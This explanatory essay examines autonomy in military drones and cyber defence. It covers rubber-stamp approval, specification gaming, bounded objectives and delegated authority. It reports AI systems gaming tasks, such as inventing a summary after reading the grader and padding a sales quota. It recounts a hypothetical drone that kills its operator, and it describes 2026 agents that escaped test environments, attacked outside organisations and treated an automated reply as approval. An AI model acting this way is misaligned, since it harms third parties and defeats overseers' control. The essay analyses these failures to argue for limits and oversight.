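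Engineers have tried to preserve the pilot's choice of target after the signal is lost. In the simplest form, the pilot picks out a vehicle on the screen and the drone's software keeps steering towards that image. The last kilometre without contact, which Horowitz described to Schneider, often works this way. A person has approved that target but can no longer call off the attack in the final seconds. Torpedoes have long raised the same issue. According to the article in The Cove, an American wire-guided torpedo becomes autonomous when its operator cuts the wire.

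Russia's V2U attack drone appears to go further. Ukraine's military intelligence agency, which published details of the drone in June 2025, said it can use AI to search for and select targets by itself. If that is right, no person has approved the particular vehicle or building that the V2U strikes. The claim comes from a country at war with Russia, and it covers what the drone can do, not how often Russian units let it choose targets. No independent test of the drone's accuracy is public.

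Jamming does not force an army to make that choice. A drone that loses contact can turn back, or attack only a target that a person has already selected. Both armies also fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, so the pilot sees the target until impact. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, and a hundred such drones probably could not manoeuvre together. But it does let the pilot of a single drone approve its attack despite jamming.

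If an army lets drones choose targets after losing contact, it has to decide in advance how much evidence they need. The Cove article calls for commanders to set a minimum number of sensor readings that must agree before a drone attacks. For example, a drone might have to detect both the shape and the heat pattern of a tank. A stricter test will make the drone miss more real targets.

### When approval becomes a formality

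Armed forces can formally keep a person in the loop even when that person cannot do the job. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, Hill and Gerras, two professors at the U.S. Army War College, predict that officers will then act like Lucy in an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy*. Lucy has to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt, falls behind and hides the unwrapped ones in her clothes. Her supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders a faster belt.

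Hill and Gerras expect officers under similar pressure to improvise. Some will approve many small decisions at once, some will accept the machine's recommendations without the required checks, and some will change the system's settings without permission, for instance so that fewer cases reach them. The records will show human approval for every decision, even though the machine in effect decides. Hill and Gerras conclude that AI systems able to make lethal decisions without human intervention are "probably inevitable".

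Their main example comes from Gaza. The magazines +972 and Local Call, citing anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender marked people as possible bombing targets. One officer said he gave each target about 20 seconds and described himself as a stamp of approval. Amoroso and colleagues treat these reports as allegations, and add that the officers knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database.

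If the reports are accurate, they weaken the claim that human approval was impossible. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each of 60 targets a day would have spent 20 minutes in total. Spending half an hour on each of 100 proposed targets a day would take 50 hours of work, or seven people on eight-hour shifts. Some of the targets may have been about to move, but no deadline comparable to a missile's flight time applied to all of them.

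Amoroso and colleagues distinguish between time that is inherently scarce, as when a missile is in the air, and time that commanders make scarce. They argue that commanders in Gaza created the scarcity by pressing reviewers to keep up with the machine and judging them on how many targets they produced. Adding reviewers or slowing the flow of proposed targets would remedy that kind of scarcity. Hill and Gerras assume that officers will be unable to slow the flow, which is true of incoming missiles but often false of an army's own list of targets.

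People also tend to rely on automated advice more than its reliability warrants, which psychologists call automation bias. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for this bias in 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw ten pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was sometimes wrong.

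People switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with a helper. Those who knew very little about AI had about a 20 per cent chance of switching after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for those with a middling background and 16 per cent for those with the most. People seem to trust the machine too readily once they know a little about AI, and to learn its limits as they know more. They also switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds.

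The experiment gives only partial support to the fear of rubber-stamping. The participants were members of the public, and their mistakes killed no one. The harder rounds had both less time and a more obscured picture, so the separate effect of time pressure is unknown. People kept their first answer in most rounds, and switching was sometimes right because the helper was often right. But real reviewers, unlike the participants, usually see the machine's recommendation before forming their own view, which probably makes it harder to resist.

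Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found a similar mixture in an online fact-checking experiment. People generally gave the AI's predictions too little weight, but they also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best-performing policy let the AI decide when it was confident and gave uncertain cases to people, along with the AI's prediction. Copying that policy in a weapon would be risky. An air-defence computer's uncertain cases may be the ones that leave no time for a person to decide, and a confident mistake about an airliner does far more harm than one about a news story.

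Fear of blame also pushes reviewers to agree with the machine. Amoroso and colleagues note that an officer who wrongly overrules the machine will be blamed personally, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the machine. They recommend clearer responsibility within the chain of command and training against automation bias. Training cannot give reviewers more time to respond to a missile, but it could help when they have minutes to decide and little incentive to use them.

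### Approving the mission

A person who cannot approve each shot can often still approve the mission. The captain of the ship facing the fast missile has 7 seconds at the moment of attack, but may have had hours beforehand to decide whether to switch the guns to automatic, what they may shoot at and when to switch them back. An operator who could review only 3 of 100 drone attacks in a minute can spend ten minutes on each of ten group tasks before launch and finish in under two hours. Jamming that begins after launch does not undo an approval already given.

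Hill and Gerras would object that this is bundling, which they list as one of the ways people lose control. Their objection is sound when a tired officer merges fifty decisions into one without telling anyone. It is weaker when a commander decides beforehand what one approval will cover, has seen tests of that kind of mission and can refuse it. Its strength depends on whether the person understands the whole bundle when approving it.

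Approving a whole mission rather than each shot means relying on older information, and the targets may have scattered by the time the drones arrive, like the tanks in Tan's example. If the communication link works, the commander can watch for such changes and cancel the mission without reviewing each shot. Otherwise, the commander must write the conditions for cancelling it into the orders before launch.

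The Cove's contributor says such orders leave open what should allow an operator to switch a weapon to autonomous operation, which signs should prompt a change in its instructions, and how the commander's responsibility changes after launch. These questions are easier to answer for a ship's gun that fires at missiles for three minutes than for a hundred drones sent to attack whatever they find along a road.

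Mission approval can become a formality too. If software proposes a new plan every few minutes and an officer spends 20 seconds on each, a single careless approval may release a hundred attacks instead of one. Group command makes the officer's work possible by reducing the number of decisions, but the benefit disappears if headquarters uses the time saved to demand more missions.

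## Why does broad authority replace fixed rules with objectives?

To approve a mission in advance, a commander has to state the permission in a form that a machine can apply. The simplest form is a rule, which pairs a list of conditions with a response. For example, a ship's gun might have a rule to fire at any object that flies faster than 200 metres a second, heads for the ship and sends no friendly identification signal. These three yes-or-no conditions give eight combinations, all of which an engineer can check in a few minutes.

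Older air-defence systems roughly follow fixed rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out that Aegis and the US Army's Patriot missile system run on deterministic "if-then" code. The same input always produces the same output, and engineers can trace why. Such systems have had tragic accidents, but people could reconstruct the logic afterwards.

### How the list of cases grows

Each extra yes-or-no condition doubles the number of combinations. A drone looking for rocket launchers around a village might have to check whether a vehicle has a launcher's shape, has a warm engine, is moving, carries medical markings, has people beside it, stands near a school or is close to friendly troops. It might also check whether the radio link works, whether a ceasefire is in force and whether another drone is already attacking. Those ten conditions give 1,024 combinations.

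| Conditions | Combinations | Time to review them at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 minutes |
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 hours |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | About 9 working years |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | About 9,000 working years |

The number of cases also grows if the right response depends on what the drone saw a minute ago as well as what it sees now. Ten conditions then produce as many cases as 20 would otherwise.

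Writing rules takes less work than these numbers imply, because one rule can cover many cases. "Never attack a vehicle with medical markings" covers 512 of the 1,024. "Attack only if all ten answers are favourable" covers all of them, with the drone attacking in one case and holding fire in the other 1,023. A default like that can work for a weapon with a narrow task, but a drone group that has to clear a district for three days would hold fire nearly all the time and achieve little. The number of cases becomes a problem when a commander expects a useful response in most of them.

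The longer a machine acts, the more likely it is to meet a case that its rules handle badly. In war, the enemy also looks for such cases. Once it works out that a gun ignores objects slower than 200 metres a second, it can send slow drones. Engineers can lower the limit, but then they need more conditions to separate slow drones from light aircraft and seabirds. The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, noted that commercial designers rarely face an opponent trying to defeat their product. Commercial designers can also simplify the surroundings, while armed forces often have to operate in a place as they find it.

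### Stating the result instead of the response

Designers can avoid a fixed list of rules by telling the machine what result to achieve and letting it work out the response. The machine then needs a way to score results, a model that predicts what each action would do, and a method for comparing plans.

Suppose a commander has six drones and wants to disable three launchers. Each drone independently has a 70 per cent chance of disabling the launcher it attacks. If the software sends two drones to each launcher, it has about a 75 per cent chance of disabling all three. If it sends them one at a time and always aims the next drone at a launcher that still works, the chance rises to about 93 per cent. Nobody has to write a rule for this, because the software finds the better plan by comparing their chances of success. It can do so again if a launcher moves.

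One sentence of instruction now covers all the combinations. The price is that nobody has reviewed the response to any particular one of them.

Using machine learning is a separate change from replacing rules with objectives, although the two often come together. A drone may follow the rule "if the image classifier reports a launcher, attack", where engineers trained the classifier on example pictures. The response is still fixed and the drone has no objective, but no engineer wrote down the criteria for recognizing a launcher. Software can also pursue an objective by ordinary calculation, without having learned anything.

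### Two official definitions

In 2016, the Defense Science Board described autonomy as the result of delegating a decision to an authorized entity that may act "within specific boundaries". It called a system automated if it follows prescriptive rules that allow no deviation. An autonomous system, by contrast, must be able to "compose and select among different courses of action to accomplish goals".

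This was stricter than the board's 2012 definition, which Bornstein (2015) quoted in *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*. Under that definition, an action could count as autonomous if it was automatic or, within specified boundaries, self-governing. By 2016 the board had stopped counting merely automatic action as autonomous, but both definitions mentioned boundaries.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017) distinguishes automated systems from autonomous ones. An automated system follows predefined rules, so a person who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous system "is capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and chooses among several courses of action. The ministry accepted that, as a result, an autonomous aircraft's overall activity will be predictable but its individual actions may not be.

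*Autonomy in Defence Systems*, guidance produced in 2013–14 by the multinational military programme MCDC, distinguishes automatic functions from autonomy by operating environment. Automatic functions need fixed inputs and rules, while autonomy lets a system reach its goals in unpredictable settings.

Critics objected to the British definition. *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*, by the campaign group Article 36, called it narrow and futuristic, and argued that a promise not to develop autonomous weapons means little if the definition covers only machines that do not yet exist. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, told Parliament that the definition set a very high and possibly unattainable bar and differed from those of many other states. The UK Ministry of Defence has since withdrawn and replaced the publication that contained the definition.

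The definitions also conflict with the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The Harpy counts as autonomous under the directive, but it looks automated under the 2016 and 2017 definitions, since it follows a fixed rule about radar signals. An army can therefore let a machine attack with no person involved at that moment, without giving the machine an objective.

### What a human subordinate adds to an order

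Supporters of broad authority compare giving machines objectives to mission command. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler describes an "intent-based framework" in which the commander authorizes a system to engage certain categories of target within defined parameters, delegating execution but not responsibility. In his view, the ethical risk comes from defining the intent ambiguously or carelessly, not from the machine's speed.

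Filler's version of intent is quite close to a set of rules because the commander still names the categories and parameters, whereas Grant left Sherman far more to work out.

A human subordinate can work from an objective because the order is only a small part of what he has to go on. If a captain tells a lieutenant to hold a bridge until dawn, she doesn't have to add that he may not blow it up to keep the enemy off it, that he may not shell the next village to get a clearer view, or that he should radio for instructions if a ceasefire begins. The lieutenant has trained with her and can guess what she would say. He has learned some of the law of war, can refuse an unlawful order, and could face a court martial. He also has the common sense to notice when an order no longer fits the situation.

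A machine may have some of this knowledge, but it has no career or liberty to lose, so only the people around it can be punished. Filler notes that the US Navy holds captains responsible for negligent collisions that happen while they are asleep in their cabins, and he applies the same principle to commanders who use AI. That gives the commander a reason to be careful before launch, but it does not deter the machine afterwards.

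In a 2016 report, the Defense Science Board expected much of the value of autonomy to come from a machine's ability to infer the commander's intent and handle situations that neither designer nor operator had foreseen. The report listed "understanding intent" among the capabilities that might become available only in the long term. It also described commercial aircraft accidents of the 1990s in which the crew and the flight computer had different goals, such as when the crew was trying to continue an approach while the computer was working to abandon it.

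The board suggested giving human teammates a record of each machine's experience, similar to a soldier's service history, and having people and machines train together. Both would help a commander learn what to expect from a machine. But the board noted that if a machine keeps learning, the tests it passed may no longer apply.

Language models have made part of the board's forecast out of date. They can read an order in plain English and often work out what its writer left unsaid. But a system can interpret an order correctly and still act against the order's purpose if the system's goal or training favours something else.

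Filler reports the argument that fear, anger and revenge lead soldiers to commit crimes that a well-designed machine would not. He replies that a machine can follow rules consistently without grasping their context, so its actions may comply with the rules and still be indefensible. His reply is strongest where the battlefield differs from the training data, and weaker for familiar tasks such as shooting down missiles.

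### Meeting the goal in the wrong way

Specification gaming happens when a system satisfies its stated goal in a way its designers or users did not intend. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested commercial AI models for it in eight settings. In one, the model played a sales agent recording confirmed sales from its emails on the last day of the quarter. There were too few valid sales to reach its quota, but the model could make up the difference using other information in the emails, such as by logging a colleague's sale or one with too large a discount. The researchers counted the model as gaming the task if it reached the quota.

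The sales task had one of the three highest average gaming rates. Every leading model the researchers tested gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings, but the rates varied widely. Grok 4 had the highest rate and two Claude models had the lowest. The researchers also compared open models before and after reinforcement learning meant to improve their reasoning. This kind of training rewards successful results. The gaming rate rose in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 per cent.

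In another setting, a model had to summarise several articles, one of which was missing. It found the file empty, read the code that would score its work, and saw that the code checked only the format. It then invented a summary, although it had understood the situation correctly.

The researchers built these tasks to contain a loophole, so the rates do not measure how often gaming occurs in ordinary use. The commercial models date from 2025, and later ones may behave better or worse. The tests do show that the behaviour extends beyond computer games and programming exercises.

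A military AI ordered to destroy ten launchers by dawn, in an area that holds only seven, has a reason to count three doubtful trucks as launchers. People can respond to quotas the same way, but an officer can also complain that the quota is absurd. A machine can do so only if someone has given it a way to report failure.

Careful wording alone is unlikely to remove loopholes from an objective. *SpecBench (2026)*, a set of tests for programming agents, cites a 2022 proof that almost every proxy can be hacked. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people really want, such as "launchers destroyed" for "a safer city". The proof does not mean that a given system will find a loophole.

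*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour by AI systems and distinguishes two sources of trouble. Sometimes the objective is flawed, as when a cleaning robot told to minimise visible clutter may push things under the table. In other cases the objective is sound, but the system breaks a limit that seemed obvious to the designers and that they never stated. Dharna and colleagues chose cases because they were surprising, so the collection cannot show how common such behaviour is.

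### The drone that attacked its operator

The best-known military story of this kind describes a simulation that was never run. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone that had to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. A human operator made the final decision on each strike. The drone earned points for each site destroyed, so it killed the operator who kept refusing permission. After its trainers took points away for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

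Hamilton then said he had misspoken and the story was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military, according to the defence news site The War Zone in *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"*. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) found no evidence that the incident happened as he first described it, and could not establish where the thought experiment came from. Hamilton still called the outcome plausible, but the story is not evidence that any real system would behave this way.

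The hypothetical still shows why a penalty can fail. Suppose each site is worth 10 points, and the operator approves six and refuses four. A drone that obeys earns 60 points. A drone that silences the operator and destroys all ten earns 100, less the penalty, so the penalty has to be more than 40 points. If the operator refuses 30 sites, it has to be more than 300. When the number of possible targets has no limit, no fixed penalty is always large enough.

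The War Zone asked why the drone would lose points for attacking its own side when designers could block such attacks altogether, for example with a geofence, a boundary the software will not let it cross. The designers could also give no points for a site the operator had refused. That would remove the reward for silencing him, although the drone might then gain by reporting doubtful sites as certain ones.

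### Bounded and open-ended objectives

A bounded objective has a stopping point and limits on time, area, means and amount, while an open-ended objective has no built-in end. This distinction matters more than the one between a rule and an objective, as two orders about the same rocket launchers show.

| | "Disable these launchers by 06:00, then return" | "Minimise enemy launches" |
|---|---|---|
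| Targets | The launchers on the list | Anything that helps the enemy launch |
| Time | Ends at 06:00 | No end |
| Completion | All the listed launchers disabled | Never, since fewer launches always score better |

The order on the left sets no limit on area or means, so a careful commander might add that the drones must stay east of the river and use no more than eight missiles. Even then, the system could exploit the order by striking a decoy and reporting success. But the missile limit restricts the damage it can do, and the order ends at 06:00.

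An order to "minimise enemy launches" leaves the system to decide what counts as a cause of launches. Fuel depots, bridges, power stations and barracks all qualify to some degree. If the system measures launches with its own radar, it could also lower the count by searching less. The order does not rule out attacking any of these targets or searching less to improve the score.

A deadline creates a further problem if the task is impossible. According to *The Troy Moment* (2026), an agent that keeps optimising after legitimate methods have failed can start searching for loopholes. Designers therefore need to allow an honest failure, such as "return and report two launchers not found". In tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, letting a model give up, or telling it explicitly not to exploit particular features of the task, substantially reduced gaming but did not end it.

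### How far competition pushes

Competition gives armed forces a strong reason to move from rules to bounded objectives. An enemy who changes tactics daily will keep finding gaps in a list of rules, and a system that can choose its own route and order of attack will cope better.

The case for moving from a bounded order to an open-ended objective is weaker. The commander has to issue a new bounded order when the old one expires. If that takes five minutes every six hours, the force loses about 1.4 per cent of its time. An open-ended objective would recover those minutes, but it would also remove every limit. The calculation changes if jamming prevents new orders for two days, but even then the commander can give the drones a longer deadline and a list of permitted targets in advance.

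Fixed rules probably become open-ended objectives through a series of small extensions. An order to attack "these four launchers" becomes "any launcher in this valley before 06:00", because launchers move. It then becomes "any launcher in this valley until further notice", because new ones keep arriving, which removes the time limit. Finally, it becomes "whatever supports launches in this valley". Each change addresses a real military problem, but none makes the drones react faster.

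Filler describes how armed forces may field systems before they understand the systems' limits, as officers come to see speed as necessary for survival. That failure of testing would make even a bounded objective more dangerous, but it isn't a reason to remove the bounds. The Defense Science Board concluded that the Pentagon must adopt autonomy faster to stay ahead of its adversaries. It still wanted every use to be governed by a command system that sets out "objectives, methods and express limitations", and wanted only people to have the right to change the rules of engagement.

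### Objectives with hard constraints

Supporters of broader authority can reply that a machine can have both rules and objectives. Engineers can let it pursue a goal while separate software blocks certain actions, however many points those actions would earn. The launcher drones could plan their attack freely, but their weapons would not release west of the river. Unlike an instruction to a language model, such a block does not depend on the model's compliance.

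Developers can also build such constraints into training. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) demonstrates specification gaming in a small simulated cleaning task and tests constrained training as a remedy. The researchers built the gap between the stated and the intended goal into the task so that they could measure the remedy's effect exactly. Commanders cannot do this for the gaps that matter most in war, because nobody has found them.

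In Hamilton's hypothetical, the trainers penalized the drone for killing its operator but not for destroying the communications tower the operator used to control it. A list of forbidden actions, like a list of rules, can leave out cases its writers did not foresee. A list of permitted targets is safer because anything left out is off limits. But it also restricts the machine to targets its writers foresaw, and objectives were meant to remove that restriction.

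Constraints also depend on accurate measurement. Software can check "east of the river" against a satellite position, unless an enemy falsifies the signal, but "no civilians" depends on a classifier. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead pictures of Houston, which would not perform well on pictures of Russia or Germany, and warns that such models can be confidently wrong. If the classifier misses civilians, a block that relies on it will let the attack through.

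Finally, the enemy can exploit the constraints as well as the rules. If it learns that the drones never fire west of the river, it can park its launchers on the west bank. The commander then has to send another weapon, seek authority for a new boundary or leave the launchers alone. Moving the boundary would allow the attack without changing what the drones may do once they cross the river.

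## How does the argument for standing authority work in cyber defence?

Advocates of standing authority argue for it most forcefully in cyber defence. An attack on a network is software that can spread between machines in seconds, and a defender's software can respond just as fast. Mistakes also seem less harmful than on a battlefield. The Cipher Brief's contributor starts with cyber because a failure there means a compromised network instead of a destroyed building, and because cyber operations do not directly threaten lives on the scale that military strikes do.

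### How soon attackers use a new flaw

Most programs contain flaws that let an outsider do things the designers never intended. When a flaw becomes public, the maker usually releases a patch, a correction that each user has to install. Attackers try to build an exploit, a working way to abuse the flaw, before users install the patch.

Defenders used to have weeks to install a patch before attackers exploited the flaw it fixed. Google's threat analysts measured an average time to exploit of 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) put the average at about minus 7 days, meaning that attackers were, on average, already using the flaw before the patch came out. That figure is based on 2025 investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business.

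The Zero Day Clock, a tracker run by security researchers, measures the average time from a flaw's disclosure to the first observed exploit. A contributor to The Cipher Brief reports that this average fell below a year in about 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. Extrapolating from the trend, the researchers projected that later in 2026 it would fall to one hour, and by 2028 to one minute. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, counted 146 newly disclosed severe flaws that attackers had exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before.

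Averages like these can mislead. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws, nine of them 10 days after their patches come out and one 160 days before. The average time from patch to exploit is minus 7 days, yet a company that installs every patch within a week is safe from nine of the ten. The averages also leave out flaws that nobody exploited.

A negative figure is weak support for automatic patching, because it means the attacks begin before a patch exists. Defenders against such attacks have to detect the intruder and contain the damage. Faster patching does help against attacks that begin hours after disclosure. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now advises organisations to patch within hours, not days. Few organisations manage that, but even that pace leaves time for a person to approve the patch.

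Mandiant's other figures support both sides. Criminals who break into a network often pass their access to a second group, which may encrypt the victim's files and demand a ransom. Kutscher reports that the median time before this hand-over fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. No analyst can step in that quickly, so the figure favours automatic defences. But intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, and for 122 days in espionage cases. Waiting ten minutes for an analyst to approve a response would add about 0.05 per cent to a 14-day delay, so better detection would save far more time than removing the analyst.

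Kutscher blamed most breaches in 2025 on human and systemic failures, and did not regard 2025 as the year in which AI directly caused breaches. AI models have since become much better at attacking networks.

### How well AI systems attack in tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, measures the length of the cyber tasks they can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that the length models could handle with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, which means task length was growing about sixfold a year instead of threefold. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, two newer models had already exceeded both trends.

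These estimates are rough at the top end, because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. The institute also capped the computing each model could use, so the estimates understate what the models can do.

AISI's newest result comes from Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated network built for practice attacks) with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into the range in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute had reported only that April, for the first time, that a model could complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

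GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). That is slow compared with a missile, and a security team working around the clock would have had most of a day to notice the attack. The price matters more, because an attacker could try 100 similar networks for $16,800, and many organisations have no round-the-clock team. The case for automated defence therefore depends partly on the number of attacks, as it does with drone swarms.

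The test did not measure how the models would do against active defenders, because the network had automated protection but no human or AI team responding to alarms. Its builders had also turned off some Windows security features, and a fault in the network gave the models a better starting position than intended. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result was not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British organisations' networks on their own.

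The testers had also disabled the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. This caveat may not hold for long, because AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones in cyber skills. Haigh expects open models to match Astra during 2027. AISI also thinks the models it tested can probably do more than they showed, and regards its result as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

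### Narrow reflexes and broad authority

A defender can respond to an attack in very different ways at the same speed.

| Response | Scope | Result if the alarm was false |
|---|---|---|
| Block one outside address for an hour | One connection | A customer cannot reach the website |
| Disconnect one laptop | One machine | One employee stops work |
| Change access rights for all staff | A whole network | Nobody can work, perhaps including the people who would fix it |
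| Disable a foreign server that the attacker is using | Someone else's computer | An uninvolved owner loses a service |

The first two are quick, narrow reflexes that are easy to undo, and many organisations already let software carry them out. The last two require broad authority, even though a computer could do them just as quickly.

What software is allowed to do can matter more than how often it makes mistakes. Suppose a company with 10,000 employees uses software that wrongly disconnects ten laptops a day, and each affected employee loses an hour of work. The company loses 10 hours of work a day. If the software may also shut down the whole network, and wrongly does so for an hour once every 100 days, that mistake happens a thousand times less often, but the company loses an average of 100 hours a day to it.

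Disconnecting even one machine can be dangerous if it controls a hospital's drug pumps. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout supports automated defence at the attackers' speed, but he warns in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that in critical settings the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as the attack. He was responding to the NCSC's proposal for AI agents that find weaknesses and defend British networks in real time.

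Patches can also do damage when they reach every machine at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The company withdrew the update within hours, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. An organisation can reduce this risk by trying an automatic patch on a few machines first, though this delays protection for the rest.

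Acting on other people's computers is riskier still. Attackers often work through machines that belong to uninvolved companies, sometimes in friendly countries. The defender usually cannot see what else such a machine does, usually cannot restore it afterwards, and may have no legal right to touch it.

### What the US government delegated

American officials have argued for years about who may approve that kind of operation. In October 2012 President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20, a secret order that The Guardian published the next year after Edward Snowden leaked it. The directive covered operations with effects outside the government's own networks and left ordinary defence of those networks to other rules. Agencies had to review proposed operations together, and the president had to approve any that were reasonably likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths,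 retaliation against the United States, or serious harm to property, foreign relations or the economy.

Even this cautious policy included a form of standing authority. If an attack was under way or imminent and there was no time to ask the president, the defence secretary could order emergency action under procedures approved in advance. The action had to be non-lethal and limited in size, scope and duration.

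Military officials complained that agency reviews took too long. In August 2018 President Trump replaced the directive with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which remains classified. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2020 that it allowed the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defence secretary for time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace. The secretary could pass that authority down to commanders. The Washington Post reported in September 2018, citing unnamed people familiar with the policy, that the military could skip the long approval process for operations that fell short of causing death, destruction or major economic harm. Operations above that threshold still needed higher approval.

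Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, soon used its greater freedom. The Post later reported that the command had cut off internet access at a Russian propaganda company around the November 2018 elections.

Critics feared that faster operations would provoke retaliation, anger allies or expose American spies working in the same networks. Agencies had already clashed in 2016 over whether to warn several allied governments that Cyber Command was preparing to attack Islamic State propaganda on servers in their countries. Members of Congress from both parties complained in 2019 that the White House would not let them read the memorandum.

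The 2018 memorandum is a precedent for standing authority, but a weak one for giving that authority to machines. It moved decisions from a committee to commanders, which saved days or weeks of discussion between agencies. It did not remove people from decisions that take seconds. The commanders also answered to a defence secretary who could question or dismiss them.

### The case for closing the loop

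The Cipher Brief's contributor goes further than the 2018 policy. AI tools can now find a flaw, write a patch and send it to a person for review. He argues that if the enemy's AI can turn the same flaw into an attack within minutes, that review may make the defender lose, because it takes up most of the response time once software does the rest.

He also doubts that some reviews do any good. His example is a Microsoft programme, reported by ProPublica in 2025, in which engineers in China maintained American government computer systems. Pentagon rules restricted foreigners' access, so American "digital escorts" entered the engineers' changes, often without understanding them. Such a review slows the work without making it safer, which is a good reason to drop it, but the Pentagon could also have hired escorts who understood the code.

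Besides leaving routine decisions to people, he wants rules that separate reversible actions from irreversible ones, contained effects from uncontained ones, and narrow consequences from broad ones. Those rules would allow software to block an address or disconnect an ordinary laptop, but would count against letting it change a whole network or attack a foreign server. His argument therefore supports much less than broad authority.

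The need for review may also fall as the tools improve. British ministers plan to use advanced AI for defence after two pilot programmes helped find and patch more than 1,000 flaws in government systems, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister*. But finding flaws is a limited task, and success at it is little evidence of how an agent would behave when given a broader task.

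### Agents that went outside their instructions

In 2026, testers repeatedly found AI agents taking unauthorised actions. In July the UK institute reported that every model it had tested for cyber skills sometimes attempted out-of-scope or prohibited actions to reach its goal, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). This is a form of specification gaming in which the agents could also affect computers outside the test.

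Between 25 and 28 July, agents in one of AISI's own evaluations targeted real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2, and most belonged to one long series by a single agent. The institute found no evidence of real harm, partly because a person recognised and rejected the most serious attempt.

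The test conditions made this behaviour more likely. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the companies' filters against cyber misuse. They had not told the agents to avoid acting against outsiders. A mistake in some instructions also made the task look impossible by permitted means, although agents sometimes went out of bounds even when the task could be done by those means.

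Other organisations had similar failures. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped an internal evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems after a testing firm's environment was left open to the internet. TechRadar reported that by October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, and that Meta and Google had each disclosed one escape from a test environment.

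The UK institute then tested for the behaviour in a simulation that touched no real systems. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out a complete supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on) against targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported that the model still did this occasionally after the testers rewrote the instructions to state that only listed, local systems were in scope. The main weakness of the test is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

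GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Designers can avoid this particular problem by making the system treat anything except an explicit yes as a refusal.

These findings weaken the argument that fast responses require broad authority. Software that can only block an address cannot attack a supplier's computer. A general agent told to "remove the intruder", with internet access and a choice of methods, might follow the intruder onto that computer as part of its task. Network controls that stop the agent from reaching outside systems would prevent this. The institute is adding such controls to its cyber tests, along with monitoring that can block actions as they happen. In its July incident, it contained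 the agents within about an hour of noticing them, but the activity had begun three days earlier. The NCSC likewise called for real-time oversight because detecting an incident afterwards "will not be enough".

Advocates can reply that the same findings point to a greater threat. An enemy may release agents without caring whether they stay within bounds, and defenders will then face more attacks. That is a good reason to automate the narrow responses quickly, but a defender gains little by letting its own agents act as recklessly.

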